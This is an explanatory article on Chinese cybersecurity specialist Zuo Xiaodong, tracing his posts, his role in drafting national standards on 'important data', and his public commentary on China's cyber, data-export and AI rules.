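# Zuo Xiaodong: Career and Work on China's Cybersecurity, Data and AI Standards

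## Education, posts and institutions

Zuo Xiaodong (左晓栋) is a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who has worked on national standards for data security and explains China's rules on networks, data and artificial intelligence to the public. He was vice-president of the China Information Security Research Institute (CISRI, 中国信息安全研究院) and later joined the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. Trivium China's *CAC's supreme data security confidence* (2024), a briefing on Chinese technology policy, calls him one of the "key architects" of the country's security framework for sending data abroad.

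### Career

Zuo appears to hold a doctorate. Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a foreign policy think tank, calls him "Dr. Zuo Xiaodong" in the foreword to Zuo's *Lies and Truth about Data Security* (2021). Chen does not name the university or subject, but describes a long career in "strategy formulation, law enactment, and standard setting", so Zuo had presumably done this kind of work for some time before the posts that can be dated.

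By December 2017 he was vice-president of CISRI. *Cybersecurity threat could cause damage 'beyond imagination'* (Cao, 2017), a report for the state newspaper China Daily, gave him that title and quoted him on why countries find it hard to cooperate against cyberattacks. He still held the post in April 2021, when SIIS published the English version of his essay rebutting a US government warning about Chinese data services. A footnote in that version also lists him as a nonresident senior fellow at SIIS, and Chen's foreword places the fellowship in the think tank's Center for International Cyber Governance. The following month, *US reports on security paint false picture* (Xing, 2021), also for China Daily, gave the same CISRI title and called him a "veteran cybersecurity expert".

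Momentum Works, which writes about Asia's digital economy, gives Zuo's employer a different name in its English summary of an interview he gave to the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekly. The interview was about the government review of the ride-hailing company Didi that began in July 2021. The summary describes him as vice president of the "China Academy of Information Security". This is almost certainly the same post, because the rank is the same and 研究院, the last word of the institute's Chinese name, can be translated as either "research institute" or "academy".

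In November 2023 Zuo was affiliated with USTC. *Design of national standard for important data security* (2023), a paper by Chen, Peng and colleagues in a Chinese journal on network security and data governance, lists him last of four authors. It gives the university as the affiliation for Zuo and another author, Shan Boshen, with no school or job title for either. He therefore moved there between the Didi interview and November 2023. The paper lists no second employer for Zuo, so he had probably given up the CISRI post by then, though authors sometimes leave out a secondary affiliation.

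Zuo stayed close to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and data regulator, after changing employers. In June 2024, as Trivium China noted, the CAC's magazine published an article he had co-written, which argued that China's system for securing cross-border data flows works and is superior.

### CISRI and the question of official standing

The affiliation "China Information Security Research Institute" does not establish whether a quoted speaker is an official, though a foreign reader may well assume so. Both China Daily articles use it without explaining who owns the institute or what it does for government, and the footnote in the SIIS essay is just as short.

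For the same article, Cao also interviewed Li Jia, a deputy director at the national centre that responds to network emergencies. Li said the centre reports security flaws to its superiors at the industry ministry, and if it finds that hackers have attacked a government department, it alerts the department and helps with repairs. Zuo described no duties of that kind. He said that countries understand cybersecurity differently and that agreement "will take time". Journalists usually quote outside experts this way, though two short newspaper quotations are limited evidence.

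Other evidence links Zuo more closely to the state. In the foreword, Chen describes him as involved in making strategy, law and standards, and Momentum Works writes that he took part in researching and drafting "many major cybersecurity policies and regulations". Neither names a law or regulation or explains what Zuo contributed to one. SIIS and Momentum Works also had some reason to stress his authority, because SIIS was publishing the essay and Momentum Works was offering readers "a trustworthy source" on a confusing event. The description is still plausible, and the article in the CAC's magazine is consistent with it. From this evidence, Zuo seems to be an expert whom regulators consult and whose views are close to theirs. His statements are good evidence of how people close to the drafting understand a rule, but they do not bind the CAC.

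### From laws to measures

A standards drafter's influence depends on where standards fit among China's other rules. *China's Cybersecurity Review System* (2025), a report by SESEC, the European standardisation expert posted to China, describes the country's legal framework for cybersecurity as one of the most comprehensive in the world. It contrasts the framework's central direction with the decentralised, consumer-oriented models of many Western countries. *New Issues under Cybersecurity Compliance* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022), a law firm's note, places three main laws at the top, followed by regulations and then rules from individual departments, with national standards alongside them.

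The Cybersecurity Law came first. It took effect on 1 June 2017, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers that treats it as the overarching law of the field. The law covers the building, running and use of networks inside China. In the English translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 3 places all cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and ties it to national security. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the legislature adopted an amendment on 28 October 2025 that strengthened the provisions on legal liability and took effect on 1 January 2026.

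Two more laws followed in 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Data Security Law matters most for Zuo's later work because its system of protection centers on "important data", a legal category for data that could endanger national security, the economy or the public if leaked or misused. Decoding China's *Data security*, a European reference page, lists security reviews for sending such data abroad among the main effects of the 2021 laws. It also argues that the laws extend state control by guaranteeing the government access to information. Zuo's 2021 essay rejects a similar charge by the US Department of Homeland Security.

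Laws of this kind state duties in broad terms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other departments then issue measures that turn them into procedures. One example is the cybersecurity review, which the government used on Didi. According to Zuo, as reported by Momentum Works, the review ran as a trial for three years from 1 June 2017, the day the Cybersecurity Law took effect. During the trial, in May 2019, the CAC published its *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Draft for Comments)* for public comment. The draft's first article cited the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law as its basis. The review applied to purchases of network products and services by operators of critical information infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm the country.

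The measures took effect in 2020, and the CAC soon rewrote them. The revised text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全审查办法* (2021), has applied since 15 February 2022. The heads of thirteen bodies signed it, including those of the state security ministry, the central bank and the securities regulator. Article 1 now also cites the Data Security Law, which gave the regulator a new basis for expanding the measures. Article 2 still covers purchases by infrastructure operators, and now also covers data handling by online platforms where this affects or may affect national security. The process took about four and a half years from the start of the trial to the revised text, and an expert who sits in on it has several chances to influence the wording.

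### TC260 and the making of a standard

Measures still leave technical questions open, such as exactly what a company must do to keep a given kind of data safe. National standards address these questions, and in this field they come from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 was called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee before it was renamed the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, and older documents and translations use the earlier name.

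TC260 is one of the technical committees under the Standardization Administration of China, the agency in charge of national standards. It also works with the CAC on cybersecurity policy. A small sign of this is that the committee's secretariat had experts translate the 2019 draft of the review measures into English, although the draft was a regulator's rule, not a standard.

Working groups do most of the technical work, each in its own field, such as cryptography or security management. A special working group on big data security brought the committee into AI some years before regulators became concerned about chatbots. It began the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*, dated October 2019, which CESI (2019), a think tank under the industry ministry, posted on its website on 1 November.

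The white paper focuses on the security of AI itself. It reviews the main threats and the work of Chinese and foreign standards bodies, and proposes a framework for future AI security standards, but sets no requirements. Its preface begins with Xi Jinping's call to watch for the potential risks of AI and the government's 2017 plan for AI development, which had asked for technical standards on subjects including cybersecurity and privacy. Appendices list the AI security standards China had at the time and give examples of security work by Chinese technology companies and IBM. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". The English translation uses "security" nearly throughout, which makes the document sound narrower than it may have to Chinese readers. The preface credits the working group as a whole and names no individual drafters, so it is not evidence that Zuo contributed.

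A national standard takes a longer road than a white paper:

1. Someone proposes a standard, and the Standardization Administration approves it as a project.
2. TC260 organises the work, and one institution leads a drafting group, usually with other universities, institutes and companies.
3. The committee publishes a draft for comment.
4. The drafters revise the text in the light of the replies, and the committee's experts review it.
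5. The national standards authorities approve the final text, give it a number and publish it.

Chen and colleagues describe a standard on the secure handling of important data, which they count as the second national standard in that area. When their paper came out in November 2023, the standard had reached the third step and the draft was open for comment. TC260 was organising the work, and USTC was leading the drafting.

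Most standards of this type carry the prefix GB/T, in which GB stands for "national standard" in Chinese and T for "recommended". Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow compulsory standards, which have the prefix GB alone, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Recommended standards still carry weight because the laws leave so much undefined. A company that must protect important data and wants to show an inspector that it has done so will find few other texts that explain what counts as adequate protection. Regulators can also refer to a recommended standard in their own measures, which makes it hard to avoid.

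Chen and colleagues wrote that their draft would set baseline security requirements for important data and strongly affect how the protection system works in practice. This is a forecast from people close to the draft, since two of the four authors worked at the university that led it.

The same paper is the firmest link between Zuo and TC260. It connects him to the committee through drafting and lists no seat or office for him there. A committee member can help decide which projects across the whole field go forward and whether the finished texts are good enough, while a drafter has a much more detailed say over a single document, down to the definitions and the wording of each requirement.

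## Drafting the national standards on important data

Under China's data laws, a company's heaviest duties depend on whether it holds "important data", as regulators define the term. TC260 worked on important data in two projects. One produced rules for identifying it, which now form Annex G of the national standard GB/T 43697-2024. The other is the USTC-led standard on handling the data once a company has identified it.

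### Early attempts at a definition

The Cybersecurity Law introduced the term "important data" in 2017. *China Issued Draft Important Data Identification Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains that operators of critical information infrastructure had to store important data inside China, but nobody had settled what the category covered. On 27 May 2017, five days before the law took effect, TC260 published a draft guideline on sending data abroad, with an appendix that listed important data in 28 industries, from oil and gas to meteorology. The draft never took effect.

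The Data Security Law then required regional and sector authorities to draw up their own catalogues of important data. They needed common criteria, and TC260 began work on these in April 2021, according to CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre for information on security trade controls. Zhong Lun adds that the committee was acting on the CAC's instructions.

Some industry insiders saw a draft in June 2021, and another version circulated on WeChat in September, before any official release. The drafters had dropped lists of industries, and the September draft instead described eight kinds of data by their characteristics, including data on the economy, on population and health, and on science and technology. It defined important data as electronic data whose alteration, destruction, leak or illegal use might endanger national security or the public interest. Personal information did not normally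 count, but statistics derived from a very large amount of it could.

Linklaters' *China - New high-octane rules for data security* compared the two versions and found the later one slightly narrower. The drafters had removed the trade secrets of state-owned entities, video from more than 500 cameras and audio involving more than 10,000 people. They also added a principle that ordinary data should flow freely. One of the chief drafters, whom Linklaters does not name, said in a commentary that the CAC had yet to give its formal views.

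### The January and March 2022 drafts

TC260 opened the next version for comment on 13 January 2022. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China clarifies scope of "critical data" in cross-border data protection regime* (2022) notes that the consultation closed on 13 March. The drafters' revised text is dated 16 March. TC260 did not publish that text on its website. Linklaters' *Key drafter reveals internal re-cut of Guideline for Identification of Critical Data* reports that it became public because one of the drafters shared it with followers on WeChat. The English title changed from "critical data" to "key data", but the Chinese term, 重要数据, stayed the same.

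The March draft replaced harm to the vague "public interest" with harm to economic operation, social stability, and public health and safety. It also limited important data to data that concerns a specific field, group or region, or that reaches a certain level of precision and scale, which did the most to narrow the category.

The March draft narrowed the definition of important infrastructure data. The January draft covered data that supported the operation of critical infrastructure, and a lawyer could read this to include a single company's data. If the government designated a bank as an operator of critical infrastructure, for example, much of the bank's everyday business data would arguably be important because it supported the bank's operation. The March draft instead covered data supporting the core business of "the industries or fields of critical infrastructure". The bank's own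 records would now qualify only if banking as a whole depended on them, and most banks' records would not. Linklaters expected the change to bring less relief to China's largest technology companies, whose customer records are so extensive that they can represent a whole sector.

The change for health data was similar. Existing guidelines for the health sector suggested that one patient's medical data could be important data. The March draft referred instead to the health of national or regional groups and to the diagnosis and treatment of the general population, so the combined hospital records of a province could qualify but one patient's file would not. Data on a "specific drug test" was an awkward exception, because it might come from a trial with few participants.

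The March draft left to other rules any leak that could seriously harm a patient or a company but not the country. According to Linklaters, the drafter explained in the post that all the listed factors are based on national security, and that the type of data must be considered together with its impact. Some parts of the draft did not favor business, however. It kept the "business secrets of key enterprises" on the list without explaining which enterprises were key. It also added three columns to the reporting form and required companies to give the authorities the names and contact details of the people responsible.

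Linklaters does not name the drafter who wrote the post. CISTEC traces the March text to an article of 26 April 2022 on a WeChat account called 小贝说安全 (roughly "Xiaobei talks security"), but does not name the account's owner. This is too little evidence to attribute the post to Zuo. His part in the identification standard is also unconfirmed, though he may well have had one, given his reputation as an architect of the rules on sending data abroad, in which important data is a central category.

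### From a separate standard to Annex G

CISTEC records one more draft, dated 12 May 2022, after which the project ended without approval. By then TC260 was preparing a broader standard on sorting all data by type and sensitivity, and it published a draft on 14 September 2022. Freshfields' *China one step closer to understanding important data and core data* notes that the foreword listed the Ministry of Public Security among the contributors. The final text, GB/T 43697-2024, came out on 15 March 2024 and took effect on 1 October. The rules for identifying important data became its Annex G.

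The standard grades data by asking what a leak, alteration or misuse would harm, and how badly. CISTEC's translation gives this scheme:

| What the harm affects | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core data | Core data | Important data |
| Economic operation | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Social order | Core data | Important data | General data |
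| Public interest | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General data | General data | General data |

In the bottom row, as in the March 2022 draft, data stays in the general class however serious the harm to one organisation or person. A note adds that harm to very large numbers of people or organisations may also affect the public or the state.

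Annex G then lists eighteen lettered factors, and data that meets any one of them can count as important. The infrastructure factor again refers to the core business of a whole industry or field, and the health factor to national or regional groups, so both changes made in March 2022 remain. A single company's infrastructure data can still qualify under a separate factor, which covers system configurations, network layouts, emergency plans and similar records that an attacker could use against critical infrastructure. The bank in the example above might have to treat its network diagram as important data, but probably not its loan book.

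Linklaters' *China: Guidelines on data classification and important data identification adopted* (2024) lists other changes since the leaked draft. The standard no longer listed data affecting political security, or undisclosed government, intelligence and law enforcement data. Linklaters guessed that the authorities had moved these into stricter classes, such as core data or state secrets. The standard supports this guess for political security, because its definition of core data includes important data that could directly affect political security. The annex also added a reference to data that may affect the security of AI, some months after China's first rules on generative AI took effect.

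### The standard on handling important data

The draft companion standard, *Information Security Technology: Important Data Processing Security Requirements*, covers how important data is handled after it has been identified, including but not limited to storage. In a paper on the standard, Chen, Zuo and their colleagues argue that data has become a factor of production and that its security now affects both the economy and the state. Important data is the main object of supervision under the legal system built on this idea, so baseline requirements are needed. The paper also describes the standard's background, drafting process, basic principles and main content, and relates the text to existing legal documents.

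The handling standard went out for comment some months before TC260 published the final identification rules, so companies had to comment on how to protect important data while its definition was still changing. A strict requirement would be far more burdensome if it applied to ordinary customer records than if it applied only to a few national databases.

It is unclear what later happened to the handling standard. CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) directs companies to a different standard, GB/T 45577-2025, for how to conduct their yearly assessments. This is weak evidence about the USTC text, because a standard on handling data serves a different purpose from one on assessing risk.

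Zuo's documented contribution is to this second project. His co-authors from outside USTC worked at a research office of Tsinghua University and the strategic consulting centre of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The paper does not list each author's contribution, so no particular requirement can be credited to Zuo.

### Is the category still too broad?

The law firm DLA Piper called the legal definition of important data "notoriously broad" in 2026. According to the firm, regulators in many sectors have issued standards, but most offer general principles that a company cannot use to decide whether a specific piece of data qualifies.

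Mondaq's *CAC reaffirms identification rules for important data* reports that the CAC's position in 2025 was that a company need not identify or report important data if its field has no rules on the subject and no department has told it to do so. CMS likewise finds that a company's status depends largely on official notice. The CAC's position protects companies in sectors without rules, but it doesn't help those in sectors where the rules are vague. DLA Piper notes that companies are still expected to identify and report their own important data.

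Newer sector rules set numerical thresholds. MLex reports that the 2025 guidelines for industry cover sensitive personal data on more than 100,000 people. In June 2026 the CAC, the central bank and four other bodies issued a guide for financial information services. According to the law firm Han Kun's commentary *从原则到细则* (2026), the guide gives fairly clear thresholds for when a collection of personal information may become important data. Drafters removed such figures from the national standard in September 2021, and sector regulators have now brought them back for their own fields.

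Free trade zones have gone further by publishing "negative lists" of data that companies may export only after a filing or approval. Beijing's covers nine industries, including medicines, civil aviation and AI training data. Each entry for important data gives a category and the conditions that data must meet. DLA Piper considers these lists the clearest guidance so far, though they formally apply only to exports by companies registered in the zones.

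Some entries are less helpful. The Guangxi list covers cross-border livestream shopping and treats as important any content that reflects China's language, history, customs and national values. It also includes key enterprises' trade secrets when they appear in scripts or training materials. Annex G of the national standard uses much the same phrases, so the local list applies the standard's vaguest wording to ordinary commerce, where few sellers would expect national security to be an issue.

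The 2026 guidance on sending car data abroad is the most detailed reply to the criticism. Eight departments issued it on 30 January 2026. Han Kun's *行稳致远* (2026) counts 29 rules for identifying important data across 51 types of data item. They include:

- raw footage of real surroundings totalling at least 2,000 hours, or at least 10 million original pictures
- several kinds of sensor and location data from at least 100,000 vehicles operating in China
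- traffic or logistics data that reflects the economy of a prefecture-level or larger area and covers at least 30 days
- remote control commands for vehicles operating in China, whatever the number of vehicles

The guidance also exempts some exports from the security assessment. For example, a manufacturer that has registered a recall with the market regulator may send software source code abroad to fix the defect.

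These figures make the category clearer but do not always make it smaller. In video from outside a car, a human face counts if its image is at least 32 pixels across, and Han Kun mentions no minimum number of faces. This is very different from the population-level test for health data. The guidance also covers technical files that may affect national technological security or an industry's competitiveness, but gives no figure for them. Han Kun warns that some design documents and source code outside the export control lists may now need a security assessment before they leave China. The critics are therefore right about the general definition and the open-ended clauses, but their complaint applies much less to a car maker whose data falls under one of the numerical rules.

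### What the label costs a company

Since 20 August 2026 the Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment have attached a detailed yearly routine to the label. A company with only general data may ignore the routine, though the authorities encourage an assessment every three years. A company with important data must do the following, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* (2026):

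1. It assesses its risks every year, and reassesses the affected part sooner if the security of the data changes materially for the worse.
2. It sends the report to its sector regulator within 20 working days of finishing, or to the cyberspace authority if no sector regulator is responsible.
3. It keeps the report for at least three years and cooperates if officials check its accuracy.

The company may do the assessment itself or hire an assessor. After a serious leak, or where its activities pose a significant risk to national security or the public interest, the authorities may require it to use a certified assessor. Law firms disagree on how many years in a row a company can use the same assessor. Allen & Gledhill reads the measures as allowing at most two, while CMS reads them as allowing three.

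According to CMS, the maximum fine in serious cases is 10 million yuan, and the business concerned may be suspended. If an assessment finds a danger to national security and the company does not fix it, officials can order the company to stop processing important data. DLA Piper says that once a regulator accepts that a company holds important data, the company's further duties include running the data on systems with a security rating of level 3 or above under China's protection scheme and getting approval before sending it abroad.

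The final measures are milder than the draft of December 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) found that the deadline for reports had doubled from 10 to 20 working days and that a compulsory report template had been dropped. The assessment also covers AI risks such as poisoned training data and models that memorise and leak personal information. A company must first know which of its data is important, and for many companies working that out will be the hardest part.

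### How a recommended standard gains legal force

Tang and Wu (2026), of USTC's School of Public Affairs, argue in *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws* that a recommended standard such as GB/T 43697-2024 can acquire legal effect. They reject two simpler views. On the first view, standards are a kind of law because they also lay down rules of conduct. Tang and Wu answer that administrative bodies make standards, for narrower purposes, and that any compulsory force they have comes from legislation. On the second, standards fall outside the law because they are not a recognised legal source. This view cannot explain the Food Safety Law, which requires food businesses to meet food safety standards.

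Tang and Wu propose "restricted citation", in which a law cites a specific definition, method or conclusion from a standard, and that part gains legal recognition only within the scope of the citation. If a law adopted the standard's rules for grading data as core, important or general, those rules would have legal effect for the purposes of that law, but the annex that divides general data into four further levels would remain voluntary. As safeguards, they add that legal principles take priority over the standard, officials must review the cited text for legality, and no court should decide a case on the standard alone.

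Xu and Liu (2025), in *The Dilemma and Breakthrough in Developing a Data Security Regulatory System*, also want data security law to cite standards directly, and consider current practice too conservative. The 2026 risk assessment measures support their view of current practice. Geopolitechs notes that the draft cited particular standards by number, but the final text mentions only "the relevant national standards". The regulator therefore does not have to amend the measures whenever a standard changes, but companies are less certain which standard an inspector will use.

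Tang and Wu include the definition of important data among the terms that a law could take from GB/T 43697-2024, but they exclude terms that legislation already defines. Their proposal may have come too late for this term, because Article 62 of the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, contains a definition. As CMS paraphrases it, important data comes from specific sectors, groups or regions, or reaches a certain precision and scale. This binding definition closely resembles the one in the leaked March 2022 draft, which was for a recommended standard.

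## Public commentary on cyber, data and AI rules

When China releases a major rule, regulators and state media usually publish experts' explanations of it. Some are signed articles headed 专家解读 ("expert explanation"), which other government websites then repost. Reporters also ask experts for comment. Zuo has provided this kind of commentary since at least 2016. China Daily alone quoted him three times between November 2016 and May 2021. His CISRI post and experience of drafting rules probably made him an obvious person to ask.

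### Expert explanation as a practice

One example of this practice is Jiang Yan's *健全数据安全法律制度 筑牢网络数据安全防线*, a signed explanation of the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, which the State Council issued on 24 September 2024. The government website of Mengcheng, a county in Anhui province, carried the piece. Jiang cites Xi Jinping's instructions on data security, then presents the regulations as adding detail to the three main laws, for instance on consent to the use of personal information and on risk assessments for important data.

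The US-China Business Council, however, objected that parts of an earlier draft went far beyond the same three laws. In comments dated 13 December 2021, on behalf of more than 260 member companies, it welcomed the attempt to clarify the rules but complained that the draft widened the definition of important data and extended security reviews of exports to all data. The final definition is narrower, so the council got at least some of what it wanted. Zuo has no known statement on these regulations.

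News reports quote experts more briefly. Xinhua Silk Road, an information service of the state news agency, quoted Li Hewu of Tsinghua University in its coverage of the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. Li said that security must become a core focus of innovation and not an afterthought. The remark supports the amendment's purpose but doesn't explain any of its clauses.

A drafter can explain what a vague clause was meant to cover and which cases the drafters had in mind. But he also has a stake in defending the result, and he may want the regulator to invite him back. Zuo's account of how a procedure works therefore deserves more trust than his judgment that it is a good one.

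### The Cybersecurity Law, 2016

Zuo's earliest known comment on the Cybersecurity Law is in China Daily's *Experts offer views on improved Web governance* (2016). The newspaper published the article on 18 November, eleven days after the legislature passed the law, as part of its coverage of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The article already described him as vice-president of CISRI, about a year before the 2017 article.

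He called the law a milestone. Until then, he argued, China could not ensure data security because nobody knew what companies and users were responsible for, "but now we have the answers in the law". He also said the law could not solve every online problem and that China needed to train more specialists and improve its technology. He approved of the new "intelligent courts", which put judicial work online, but warned each court to be careful with people's privacy and suggested a rule to protect personal information. This mild warning is about the closest he comes to criticising a state body in his known comments.

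The law assigned duties, but "answers" was too strong a word while important data was still undefined and the cybersecurity review had no final measures.

Foreign companies had other complaints. In an August 2016 Reuters report carried by Fortune (2016), business groups objected to invasive security reviews and onerous requirements to keep data in China, and warned that the rules would isolate the country technologically. The foreign ministry replied that the law would not discriminate against foreign companies or obstruct trade. On the day the law passed, Zimmerman (2016), then chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, agreed that the government was right to want secure systems, but said broad limits on sending data abroad would "provide no security benefits". He also said that some of the reviews could weaken security and expose personal information, and that the drafters had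 ignored most of the chambers' suggestions.

Zuo's answers in China Daily do not address these objections, but a CAC official, Zhao Zeliang, responded to them in a talk that USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law* summarises for American technology companies. Zhao said that terms such as "secure and reliable" and "indigenous and controllable" meant the same thing, applied only to companies and products that sold into critical infrastructure and might affect national security, and were not meant as trade barriers. His explanation was more useful to a foreign supplier than Zuo's general praise because it indicated who had to comply. The revised review measures later went beyond this limit by extending to online platforms.

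### The US data security advisory, 2021

Zuo's longest public statement rebuts a warning that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued to American businesses on 22 December 2020 about the risks of data services and equipment from companies linked to China. He published the rebuttal in Chinese in January 2021 and in English that April, and repeated its main points in an interview with China Daily on 4 May.

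The central dispute concerns Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The US Department of Homeland Security concluded that the law compels Chinese companies to hand over data they collect at home and abroad. Zuo replies that Article 7 is only a statement of principle, and that the department ignored Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organisations. He compares the duty with the US naturalisation oath, in which new citizens promise to bear arms or do other national service when the law requires it.

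Zuo is right that Article 7 does not mention handing over data. Article 8 is a weaker defence than he suggests, because it restricts how the agencies behave but gives a company no right to refuse them. The oath is not a close comparison either, because it concerns a citizen's personal service and not a company's customer records. Two months after the English version appeared, the legislature passed the Data Security Law. Its Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data for national security or criminal investigations, subject to a strict approval procedure. The DHS therefore overstated what the intelligence law required, but its basic worry about government access was reasonable.

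Zuo's case on encryption is stronger. According to the DHS, companies using approved encryption in China had to give the government their keys. Zuo answers that no Chinese law requires this. He adds that Article 31 of the Cryptography Law, which the DHS cited, sets up a platform mainly for publishing and looking up industry information.

In the interview with Xing, Zuo also defended rules that require companies to store data locally. He argued that the United States claims access to data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, so it cannot object when other countries protect their own. This is a fair charge of double standards, but it does less to justify local storage. If US law reaches an American company's data wherever it is, moving the servers to China does not by itself put the data out of reach.

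The essay is much more combative than Zuo's work on standards. It calls the advisory "extremely sinister", and its longest chapter, at eighteen pages, is about American surveillance. Another chapter promotes the Global Initiative on Data Security, a Chinese proposal from September 2020 whose eight commitments include opposing back doors in products. Much of the essay reads more like a diplomatic reply than an explanation of Chinese law, although Chen's foreword presents it as scholarly critique.

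### The Didi review, July 2021

Zuo explained the Didi case in the interview that Momentum Works summarised. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the government announced a cybersecurity review, and soon stopped the company from registering new users.

Many observers assumed that the government was treating Didi as an operator of critical infrastructure, because the review measures then in force dealt mainly with such operators' purchases. Zuo called this reading uninformed and incomplete. He said the measures also allowed a review of any network product or service that might affect national security, once the review office had approval from the central cyberspace authorities. A reader who concentrated on the purchasing rules could easily have missed this clause. Any of the twelve agencies in the review system could start the process.

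He also said that a few smaller companies had gone through a review before Didi. According to World Law Group's *Introduction to Cybersecurity Review System in China*, the office had not publicly announced a review of any company since the measures took effect in June 2020. Both statements can be true if the earlier reviews took place in private, but Zuo's statement is the only evidence of them available to outsiders.

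His explanation of the review's motive is less complete. He said that the review was mainly about leaks of confidential data and personal information, and that China treats domestic and foreign companies alike. He added that officials did not have to wait for a company to go public before reviewing a dangerous product. That may be so, but they began this review just after Didi's listing. *After Didi Fiasco, China Imposes Cybersecurity Reviews on Foreign IPOs* (Lemert and Runde, 2021) notes that the listing apparently surprised regulators, who reportedly thought their warnings had stopped it.

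The regulator's next steps also suggest that the listing was a reason for the review. On 10 July the CAC published a draft under which any operator holding personal information on more than a million users would have to apply for a review before listing abroad. The final version added the securities regulator to the twelve agencies. Concern about data and anger over the listing are compatible, because a foreign listing can expose a company's records to foreign authorities. The Internet Governance Project's *Chinese data nationalism targets Didi platform* (2021) goes further, treating the review as a move to subordinate a major private company. The timing is also consistent with this view but does not prove it.

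Zuo expected a normal review to take 45 working days, with 15 more for a complicated case. On that timetable, the Didi review would have ended by about the end of September 2021. The CAC announced its penalty, a fine of 8.026 billion yuan, in July 2022. Zuo was right that a fine was possible, but a case of this size took much longer than the published time limits.

### Sending data abroad, 2024

The core of the data export system that Zuo defended in the CAC's magazine in June 2024 was a set of measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in July 2022. They required a government security assessment before a company sent any important data abroad. A company also needed one to export personal information if it met any of these conditions:

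- it operated critical infrastructure
- it handled the personal information of at least a million people
- since 1 January of the previous year, it had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive personal information of 10,000

The CAC eased these rules on 22 March 2024, about three months before the article appeared. The new provisions exempted some necessary transfers and raised the threshold for non-sensitive information from 100,000 people to one million, counted from the start of the current year. A retailer that sends the non-sensitive details of 150,000 customers abroad each year would have needed an assessment under the old rules. It can now use a standard contract or a certification instead.

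Han Kun's *春和景明，波澜不惊* (2024) describes the change as a welcome fix for problems in security assessments and contract filings, and notes that the CAC stayed cautious about important data and sensitive personal information. The case that the system works is therefore stronger for the 2024 version than for the original. The CAC's own revision suggests that foreign companies were at least partly right about the burden, even if Zimmerman's claim that such limits bring no security benefit was too sweeping.

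### Generative AI

Zuo has made no known public statement on generative AI, the labelling of AI content or AI agents. The generative AI rules changed a great deal between draft and final text. The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023 and issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, with six other departments in July. The measures took effect on 15 August.

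The main change was to the scope. The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China, and the final version dropped the word "develop", as Han Kun's comparison of the two texts (2023) shows. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's final text also excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A bank that uses a chatbot only to help its staff write reports is outside the measures, but they apply if it opens the chatbot to customers. Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023) credits public comments for the change and expects it to make compliance much easier for developers still working on a model.

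The draft would also have allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan and orders to end a service permanently. PwC's August 2023 commentary notes that the final Article 21 contains neither. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials are to seek a correction first, and may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. Deleting the clause mattered less than it might seem, because companies can still face fines under the Cybersecurity Law and the other data laws, and those can be far higher.

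The Japanese discussion paper *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島 [Kawashima], 2025) describes the revision as a sudden turn from a heavily controlling draft to rules that take more account of innovation. That seems right for research and internal use, but public services still face detailed requirements, many of which come from TC260.

On 4 March 2024 the committee released TC260-003, a technical document that covers training data, models and security measures. According to SESEC, it gives providers a clear standard for the security assessment required by Article 17 of the Interim Measures. CSET, which translated the document, counts more than 30 named risks. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information, are familiar in other countries, while the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history are specific to Chinese censorship. Unlike an October 2023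 draft, the final text includes a check on the supply chain for the hardware that models run on.

A national standard on the same subject followed on 25 April 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard, expresses doubt in its introduction that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. TC260 has since given the subject more attention. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that four of the eight plenary speeches at the committee's meeting dealt with AI security, and that the committee set up a separate working group for it.
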